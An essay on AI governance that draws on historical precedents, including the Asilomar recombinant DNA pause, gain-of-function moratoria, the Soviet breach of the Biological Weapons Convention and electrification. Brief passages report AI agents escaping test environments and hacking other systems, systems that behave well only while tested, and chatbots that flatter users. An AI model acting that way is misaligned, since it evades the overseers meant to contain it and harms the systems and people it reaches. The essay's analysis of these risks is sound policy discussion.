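In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, which they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with DNA from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in animals. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts that a colleague, Robert Pollack, worried about the tumour genes getting into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain his staff were safe, so he put off further experiments.

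Other researchers went ahead, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli* and shown that the genes worked there. In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They acknowledged acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

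In February 1975, about 150 scientists met for four days with some lawyers and 16 journalists at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Most of the scientists agreed that research should resume if the precautions matched the risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of containment. The precautions ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind air locks and showering on the way out. DNA from a frog could be used in a low-risk laboratory, but DNA from a monkey needed a moderate-risk one because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that infect people. The scientists thought a few experiments, such as copying genes for toxins, were too dangerous for any existing laboratory.

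The NIH turned these recommendations into guidelines in July 1976. It numbered the levels of physical containment P1 to P4 and added three levels of biological containment, based on how weak the bacteria were. For the middle level, researchers had to use bacteria weakened so much that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. For the top level, feeding tests in animals also had to confirm that the bacteria were safe.

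### Why the pause held

Few laboratories could do these experiments in 1974, and the people who signed the letter ran several of the best ones. Cohen and Boyer, who were among them, led the world in the work they were giving up. Pausing their own research made it easier for the signers to ask their rivals to stop.

The NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money from anyone who ignored the guidelines. Scientists took this seriously. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, found that it had copied the rat insulin gene using carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet approved. The team destroyed the copies and started again.

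Scientists at Asilomar also faced a narrow question, which was whether modified organisms might escape and make people ill. They could agree on ways to reduce that risk without agreeing about much else, and during the meeting they found a technical solution, which was to breed bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. The pause was also short. Scientists who stopped in July 1974 expected a meeting within months, and most could restart after it was held in February 1975.

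Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that the participants accepted rules partly because they feared the federal government would impose harsher ones. Congress considered several bills in the following years but passed none.

In *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995), Berg and Maxine Singer, another of the organisers, say that all scientists observed the pause. Nobody inspected laboratories to check, so this means only that nobody knows of a violation. Berg and Singer also report that researchers had since done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. By 1995 most of the work was unregulated, and good high schools were teaching it.

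James Watson, who helped to discover the structure of DNA and had signed the 1974 letter, later called the pause "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations magazine. He was right that the danger was small, but nobody had much evidence of that in 1974, and a delay of a few months was a small sacrifice for finding out more. The case shows that scientists will stop briefly when they lose little by it, but not that AI companies will stop for years when they stand to lose billions.

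### Gene-edited babies and dangerous viruses

Biologists tried to repeat the success of Asilomar with CRISPR, a cheap and precise method of editing genes. In March 2015 Berg and other prominent scientists called for a worldwide moratorium on germline editing, which makes changes that descendants inherit. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Vermeer notes that the experiment broke Chinese regulations and that other researchers had known about it but didn't stop it. A court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

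Many more laboratories could use CRISPR in 2018 than could work with recombinant DNA in 1974. Chinese investigators said He Jiankui had raised the money for his experiment himself, so no outside funder could refuse it. The debate was also broader than in 1974, because people who agreed that the method was unsafe still disagreed about whether it would be ethical once it was safe. When scientists called for another moratorium in 2019, several leading colleagues opposed it. Later reports from the American national academies and the World Health Organization proposed conditions for clinical use but did not recommend a strict moratorium.

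Virologists have had a longer argument about gain-of-function research, in which they make a virus more transmissible or more deadly to learn how it might evolve. In January 2012, after two teams made bird flu spread between ferrets, flu researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days. They resumed it after about a year.

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some risky research on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause affected 21 projects, though the NIH later let ten of them continue. It ended in December 2017, when the government began to review risky proposals individually. The pause was more enforceable than a promise between scientists, but it did not cover laboratories that used private or foreign money. It lasted three years because scientists disagreed about whether the experiments were worth the risk, and better containment could not settle that disagreement.

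President Trump set stricter limits in May 2025. He ordered agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight, and to suspend it at home until officials had written a new policy. He also asked for a plan to control work that the government does not fund. An AI policy based on public grants would leave much more research uncovered, because private companies pay for nearly all of the most advanced work.

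### The treaty the Soviet Union broke

The Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar. According to Vermeer, they supported the agreement and said that a politically divided world could still have "an undivided scientific community". Cobb writes that members of the delegation were involved in a secret biological weapons programme.

That programme violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Countries signed the treaty in 1972, and it took effect in March 1975, a month after the conference. The British had also proposed a research ban and on-site inspections, but the Americans and Soviets removed both from the text (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). In late 1971, while diplomats were still preparing the treaty, Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their programme.

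The Soviet programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, some designed to produce thousands of tonnes of agents within a year if war seemed likely. The National Defense University's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes how the Soviets hoped to use recombinant DNA to create new bacteria and viruses for weapons. They had tested 13 agents by 1990, but their stockpiles still consisted of strains that had not been genetically modified.

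Western governments got firm evidence only in 1989, when the director of one of the laboratories defected to Britain. American and British officials raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times, and Gorbachev denied that the programme existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

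The Biological Weapons Convention is a warning against relying on an AI treaty that nobody can check. An agreement on very large training runs might be easier to check, but one on what researchers do with the chips they already have would pose much the same problem as the Convention.

### Bacteria that nobody has built

The most recent attempt at restraint in biology concerns mirror bacteria, which no one has made. Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, and living things consistently use one form of each. All known life uses right-handed DNA, for example. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule.

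In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned in *Science* against making mirror bacteria. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises their concern that such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Antibiotics and the viruses that infect bacteria might not work against them either, so they could spread through the environment with little to stop them. Some of the scientists had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

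So far the restraint seems to be holding. In *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, Ireland (2026) reported in July that no group is known to be trying to build a mirror organism, and that experts think building one would take another 10 to 30 years. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have said they will not fund such attempts, and ECOticias reports that a UNESCO bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. But in March the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life is growing. Researchers have already built mirror enzymes that can copy mirror genetic material.

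Scientists disagree about how early to stop. Mirror molecules could make good drugs because they last longer in the body, and United Nations University reports that the UN board considers them low-risk. But each mirror component that chemists learn to make brings a whole mirror cell closer. *Mirror Life* (2025) cites a debate in Nature and at two scientific meetings that September about where research should stop. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for government action.

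Giving up mirror bacteria is relatively easy because hardly anyone has a use for them, and a company can make a mirror drug without building a mirror cell. AI companies would find it harder to separate the danger from the product. The biologists also started their debate long before anyone could build mirror bacteria. Cobb argues that debates about whether to develop a technology need to happen before large commercial interests are involved.

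### What the scientists left out

Critics of Asilomar fault its narrow agenda. Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* argues that the organisers excluded biological weapons and ethics, gave little attention to ecology, and invited nobody from the developing world. Senator Edward Kennedy complained at the time that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." When companies later began selling genetically modified crops, people in many countries raised objections that the conference had ignored, such as corporate control of seeds and effects on wild species.

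The people who wrote the rules also had an interest in them. A few weeks before the conference, Berg learned that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly applied for a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had become public, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich.

Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees Asilomar's real legacy as the idea that scientists should govern themselves. Shobita Parthasarathy, a specialist in science policy, thinks this legacy has damaged trust in science. She also thinks people feel the effects of technology policy but have little chance to shape it (Ford School of Public Policy, *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar's legacy*).

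Berg and Singer reply that they deliberately left out ethical and legal questions because time was short, most applications were still speculative, and safety was urgent. They add that the scientists' openness led to a wider public debate, which produced support for a measured approach.

Their reply is convincing about the four days at Asilomar, since a conference that tried to settle the ethics of altering human beings would probably not have agreed on laboratory rules. It is less convincing about who should have taken part afterwards, because ordinary people handled the subject well when they were asked to. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of local residents to study them. The panel heard from both sides for months and then recommended letting the work go ahead with somewhat stricter precautions.

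Leaving out weapons was more serious. The new treaty that seemed to have dealt with them had no inspectors. An agreement among AI companies that covered only accidents would have a similar gap, since governments want AI for military purposes too.

### Calls to slow down AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Vermeer writes that AI developers, including many of the signatories, promptly ignored it. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced a new AI company in July. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he had not signed, and there is no sign that the letter changed his plans.

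The six-month pause in AI training that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 resembled the 1974 pause in genetic engineering in that it was short and affected only a few organisations. But no public funder could enforce it, and the institute's concerns ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of control over civilisation. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, so most of the signatories were asking other people to stop. The choice of six months was also arbitrary. The biologists had used their pause to agree on precautions they knew how to take, such as using bacteria that die outside the laboratory, while AI researchers had no precaution as dependable.

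In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI helps to build its successors. This request was narrower than the demand of 2023. Like Berg's group, the signatories do the work themselves, but they don't decide what their companies train. They were also asking for the means to slow down later, so their letter is more like the biologists' request for an NIH committee than the pause itself.

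In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and Axios (2026) reports in *AI leaders beg* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. These men can stop projects at several of the leading laboratories, so their support matters more than signatures. But they had no funder or regulator to hold them to it, and slowing AI in general is a much vaguer aim than postponing two types of experiment. In November Anthropic and OpenAI released new models that tied for first place on Epoch AI's capability index (Epoch AI, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). The companies might have moved even faster without the call for a slowdown, but they did not visibly pause.

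On 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal, described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026). Laboratories would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. This is close to the Asilomar principle that greater risks require stronger containment.

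The suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of 8. At one in four it would be 4, so a lower figure means better prediction. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to collaborate and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable through trial and reward without improving its text prediction.

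OpenAI's proposal addresses a narrower question than the earlier appeals did, and it involves few laboratories if Chinese developers aren't counted. But nobody is yet in place to enforce it, and it would not be a short pause, because the limits would continue for as long as AI kept improving. The hardest part may be agreeing on what counts as an adequate safeguard. An NIH official could check whether a laboratory had air locks, but nobody has an equally simple test of whether a company can control its best model.

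If the reports are right, the pause in AI research on cryptography resembles the 1974 pause more closely than any of these do. It involves three companies and one kind of research, and the companies give up little revenue by waiting. The most realistic use of the Asilomar example may be to persuade companies to put off particular experiments while they continue most of their work.

### Competitors who agree to slow down

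Berg's group could ask other scientists to stop without worrying about competition law. AI companies sell rival products, and American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that limit what they offer customers. Good intentions may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Several executives praising the same idea is weak evidence of a secret deal, but a written promise to delay new models would be much easier to attack in court.

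Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for one. Both positions are reasonable, because sharing test results carries much less legal risk than agreeing on release dates. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reports that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, but customers could still sue whatever it answers.

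A company can pause alone, but it may then fall behind. Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026. The Next Web reports in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the organisers of a November statement criticising Anthropic cited this decision against the company.

The government could also require the delay, as Amodei's proposed legislation would. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, and their competitors have to obey it too. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Kennedy had a similar objection to Asilomar, and to address it he wanted the decisions made in public.

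## Is AI like electricity or the internet?

People who compare AI to electricity or the internet expect it to change the economy as much as those technologies did, but over decades, which would leave time to deal with problems as they appear. They would therefore rather control how people use AI than rely on export controls, treaties or pauses to limit who builds powerful AI or how quickly they build it.

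Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can keep under control without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word does not mean minor. The introduction to an October interview with Narayanan, The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), contrasted their view with the idea that AI is an "alien mind" for which past technologies offer no guide.

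### Why factories were slow to use electricity

A general-purpose technology is worth much more combined with other inventions than on its own. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who developed the theory in the 1990s, pointed out that this can delay both the technology's adoption and the inventions that would use it. For example, toolmakers have little reason to design machines for electric motors while few factories have electricity, and factories have little reason to install electricity while few machines need it.

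Narayanan and Kapoor therefore distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and diffusion, the process by which a society adopts those products. For example, a laboratory might take a few months to train a model that reads X-rays well. A software company then has to fit it into hospital record systems, and hospitals have to decide who checks its work, who pays for it and who is liable for its mistakes. A better model does little to speed up those decisions.

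Their main historical evidence is the economic historian Paul David's 1990 account of American electrification. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. At the turn of the century, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, and they took about two more decades to supply half. Electricity took nearly 40 years to clearly raise national productivity.

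In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned an overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. The first owners to electrify often replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts, which saved them little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines on a single floor in the order of the work and switch off idle ones. But this required new buildings and different training, so an owner whose steam factory still ran well had good reason to wait.

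AI will probably take effect faster than David's history of electrification suggests, because most office workers already have a computer and can start using AI the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to software is different from changing how an organisation works. They are right, but electricity was delayed partly because factories had long-lived buildings and steam engines, and such equipment is less of an obstacle for AI outside robotics.

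They also argue that safety concerns slow adoption where mistakes are serious. One of their examples is a tool that the medical software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting that the doctor already suspected an infection. The example also counts against their argument, because many hospitals were using the tool before independent researchers found the problem.

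### Accidents, insurers and wiring codes

In the 1880s, electricity companies in New York strung their wires on poles above the streets. An 1884 state law required companies to bury such wires, but they resisted, partly in court. In October 1889, telegraph lineman John Feeks touched a live wire in Manhattan and died in front of a crowd. City workers then cut down many wires, and much of New York went back to gaslight that winter.

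Edison, whose company sold direct current, used the deaths to attack competitors who sold alternating current. He claimed that burying the wires would only bring the danger indoors, and said he would like to "prohibit entirely the use of alternating currents". AI companies could use accidents in the same way, by asking for rules that favor their own products.

Insurers did more than Edison to make electricity safe. In 1881 New York's fire insurers published rules for installing it, and they charged less to insure buildings that followed them. In 1897 insurers, engineers and other groups agreed on a National Electrical Code, which cities wrote into law and sent inspectors to enforce. Insurers also paid for a laboratory, now called UL, to test sockets, switches and wires. In 1898 it published a list of those it approved.

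This system worked well because investigators could usually trace an electrical fire to its cause, the insurer had to pay for the damage, and the accidents were small enough for people to learn from them. The same methods should work for AI accidents that share these features, but not for a disaster too large for anyone to insure against or learn from.

Electricity is also a poor example of light regulation. From 1882 a British company needed official permission to supply it, and Parliament let local authorities buy the company out after 21 years. That discouraged investors so much that Parliament doubled the period in 1888. In 1926 the British government set up a public board to build a national grid, which private companies had failed to do, and electricity became cheaper. American states set the prices that power companies could charge. Governments didn't license the invention of better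 dynamos, but they closely controlled the companies that supplied electricity.

### Controlling AI where people use it

Narayanan and Kapoor think people should control AI mainly at the point of use. In their example, a criminal uses a model to write emails that trick employees into revealing their passwords. The model has no information about whether a persuasive email is for marketing or fraud, because only the criminal's software connects the email to a list of victims. Email filters and browser warnings can stop the fraud no matter who wrote the text.

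For AI that acts by itself, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend controls between trusting the model and having a person approve each action. A company can limit an agent's access, monitor it, make its actions reversible, and stop it automatically when something goes wrong, as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. They expect this kind of supervision to become a large part of many people's jobs.

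Self-driving cars are their best example. Waymo was careful and became the leader, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and closed. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars are involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure, although they continued to operate on city streets. The state could limit one dangerous use without restricting AI research. But cars are an easy case, because a crash is visible and everyone knows whose car it was.

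Control at the point of use works less well if a system does harm before anyone releases it. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the European Union's AI Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research (The Next Web, 2026, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving an agent a way to reach outside systems is already a kind of use. Controlling use would then mean supervising AI companies' work inside their laboratories, which is close to the regulation of development that Narayanan and Kapoor want to avoid.

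### How governments treated the internet

The US Department of Defense funded the network that grew into the internet. Researchers published the internet's technical standards so that anyone could connect, and groups of engineers, mostly outside government, still maintain them. The National Science Foundation ran the main American network until 1995, when private companies took over. In 1996 Congress protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted. A law passed in 2000 made electronic signatures valid, which helped online business grow.

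After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions online. The eventual law applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. Kapoor and Narayanan describe this debate in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They conclude from this and similar debates that governments should not automatically respond to a new technology with extraordinary measures.

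Kapoor and Narayanan also take the internet as their model for resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Self-copying programs called worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping websites. Software companies responded by repairing flaws faster and paying people to report them, and programmers used freely available tools to search their own code for mistakes. Governments did not limit who could own a computer. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful and that government help might have reduced the damage.

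They think non-proliferation would fail for AI because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think depending on a few approved models would be dangerous, since one flaw could affect everyone, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows. They would rather have suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders, and would like schools and hospitals to get help using AI to test their own security.

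This argument conflicts with what Kapoor and Narayanan say about slow diffusion. As they acknowledge, an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change how it works, but a hospital defending itself does. If hospitals are slow to adopt AI, they will also be slow to adopt the defences. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run. They estimate that it delays the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most, and treat this as a reason to put resilience first. Yet those months matter most to organisations that are slow to protect themselves, so limited restrictions and resilience can work together.

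Most of the resilience measures in their 2025 essay would be useful whatever AI turns out to be like. The exception is the release of open models, which they support because it promotes competition and helps defenders. They recognise it could also make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. But nobody can recall an open model, so a government that changed course could only stop later releases.

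### Social media

Critics of light regulation often point to social media. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that social media companies neglected safety and that regulators were slow. They add that TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms. They say social media differs from cars partly because a crash has an obvious cause, while researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does and to whom.

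Social media also spread much faster than electric motors. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006 and had a billion users by 2012. Australia's ban on accounts for children under 16, one of the strictest national rules so far, took effect only in December 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory of slow diffusion fits organisations that have to reorganise much better than it fits a free app that people use alone.

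Some of AI's effects have already followed the same pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that harm from AI companions and from chatbots that flatter their users took most observers by surprise, whereas the widely predicted manipulation of elections did not happen. They conclude that governments should prepare to react quickly, since nobody can predict such effects reliably.

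Courts may find chatbots easier to deal with than social media. Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The complaints describe medical advice and responses to people considering suicide. A company may have a record of such a conversation, so a court can read what the chatbot wrote. It is much harder to show what years of scrolling did to a teenager. But even with a full transcript, a court has to decide whether the chatbot caused the harm.

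### Industrialisation instead of a bomb

Dwarkesh Patel uses a similar comparison to argue against government control of AI companies. In early 2026, the US Department of War declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because it would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have had reason to destroy the company. Patel (2026) replies in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that AI is closer to industrialisation, with thousands of uses in every part of the economy, than to a bomb, which does one thing.

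Patel argues that the logic of the nuclear comparison would have justified governments in seizing any factory during the industrial revolution. Industry did produce terrible new weapons, including poison gas and eventually nuclear bombs, but free societies banned or regulated those weapons without taking over industry as a whole. He wants similar bans on destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, and laws to stop governments from using it for mass surveillance. He worries that officials could abuse a general AI regulator, because they could interpret terms such as "catastrophic risk" however they want.

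The history supports his argument less than he suggests, because democracies took control of much of their industry during the world wars. AI's dual use is a more serious problem for his argument. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Derek Thompson that AI is like a factory that produces cars, scooters and nuclear weapons all at once. A ban on the weapons is hard to enforce without monitoring the factory.

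In April, Patel compared AI chips to enriched uranium in his interview with Jensen Huang. This is compatible with what he wrote in March, which was about how much power a government should have over its own companies rather than what they should sell to a rival country. He also says his March argument depends on competition. If one company gained such a lead that it might take over the world, he would no longer want it in private hands.

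### Rules without a licence

People who see AI as a general-purpose technology usually want governments to combine several kinds of regulation:

- The regulator of each industry sets rules for AI in that industry. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration would judge a diagnostic tool and the Federal Aviation Administration an autopilot.
- Courts make companies pay for harm that they should have prevented, which also gives insurers a reason to demand precautions.
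- Engineers agree on technical standards, and auditors check whether companies follow them.
- Developers disclose information about their most capable models and report serious incidents, and the law protects employees who reveal dangers.

Nobody would need a licence to train a model or publish its weights. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, points out that this would still allow laws on harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes and environmental damage.

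Kapoor and Narayanan do not rule out stronger measures. They want better justification for any rule that restricts people before harm has occurred, burdens companies that aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. Requiring a licence for every new model would probably do the first two, even if a legislature approved it.

Sector rules have a gap, though, because an agent that manages someone's email, bank account and medical appointments falls under several regulators, each of which sees only part of what it does. Resilience also depends on thousands of hospitals, power companies and local governments, while a restriction on new models might need the cooperation of only a few AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government is bad at the patient, coordinated policymaking that resilience requires. They think it should improve,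 but this weakness strengthens the case for restrictions in the meantime.

### Adoption and capability in 2026

Figures from 2026 mostly support the claim that adoption is slower than progress in the laboratory. A quarter of American businesses use AI, though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit stayed at 37%.

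The difference between 53% and 16% illustrates why, as Narayanan and Kapoor's guide points out, we learn little from counting users unless we also know how often they use AI and what for. They cite research from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Still, four years after ChatGPT's release, AI has probably spread further in business than electric motors had in factories 18 years after Edison's first power stations.

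Capabilities have advanced much faster. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859 (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The same month, the research group METR analysed OpenAI's records of how well its models predict text and found that the models' error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025 (METR, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

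Narayanan and Kapoor say that even a large breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their view, because it concerns impacts. This makes the view hard to test. The adoption figures don't settle the matter either, because someone who expects AI companies to automate their own research first would also expect most other businesses to adopt AI more slowly.

They did make one testable prediction, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They think skilled forecasters are already close to the limit that chance allows. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been about 20 points in spring 2025. We would expect a tie if both teams had reached the limit, but also if AI were about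 to overtake people, so the next few contests should help distinguish the two.

A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* says Narayanan has also said he would change his mind considerably if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Programmers already have something like it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days. But computers can test code automatically, and most office work can't be checked as quickly.

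### A technology that may improve itself

The most common objection to the comparison is that electricity does not pursue goals or design better versions of itself. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI a normal technology. Steam engines pumped water from the mines that supplied their coal, and electric tools helped to make better motors, but people invented the improvements. If AI did most of the research on its successors, the slow pace of earlier revolutions might be no guide to how quickly AI's abilities would grow.

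Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits on AI come from outside the technology. A drug trial still takes years to show whether patients live longer, however capable the AI that designed the drug. They also argue that a system that interpreted its goals too literally would fail early, because organisations give a system important decisions only after it has handled minor ones well. This argument is reassuring about systems that make obvious mistakes, but less so about systems that behave well only while people are testing them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect engineers to solve that problem.

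They have become more cautious about self-improvement. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through self-improvement. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will try to measure how close AI is to that point. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. The three researchers think AI is much better at problems with answers that are easy to verify, such as mathematical proofs, than at open-ended research.

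Reports from inside the companies are mixed. In October, Google DeepMind said it had not seen its progress speed up significantly, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's most senior executives, called self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). Both statements could be true if AI is speeding up some of the work while people still direct it.

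Makrehchi proposes five tests for whether AI has stopped behaving like earlier general-purpose technologies. The last column applies them to late 2026.

| Test | Sign of a break with the past | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Simple trends stop predicting how well AI performs | Text prediction is improving much faster than the earlier trend |
| Self-improvement | AI improves its own training without human oversight | AI writes much of the code, but people still direct the work |
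| Governance | Harm grows faster than oversight | Regulators can restrict driverless cars, but their power over tests inside AI companies is in dispute |
| Resources | Compute, energy and data no longer limit progress | Chips and grid connections are still scarce |
| Absorption | Changes overwhelm employers, schools and courts within months | Most businesses are adopting AI gradually |

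## Can AI be made safe the way aircraft, medicines and reactors were?

Most early safety rules for electricity came after people had started using it. With aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors, governments eventually made companies show that a product was safe before selling or running it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls cars, aircraft and drugs the best analogy for AI at its current stage, because they are essential to the economy but can kill many people if someone designs or operates them badly. He wants an AI regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft.

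### Aircraft

A manufacturer needs a certificate for each new type of airliner. The wing must withstand one and a half times the heaviest load engineers expect in service, and everyone on board must be able to get out within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. Any failure that would destroy the aircraft must be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can fly that long to check, so engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of the parts. If a system and its backup each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, provided nothing causes them to fail together.

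Accident investigators look for dangers that certification missed. In early 1954 two Comets, the first model of jet airliner, broke up in the air. British engineers put a Comet's fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out of it to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights, until metal fatigue split it open. They published the cause, so rival manufacturers could design against it too. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

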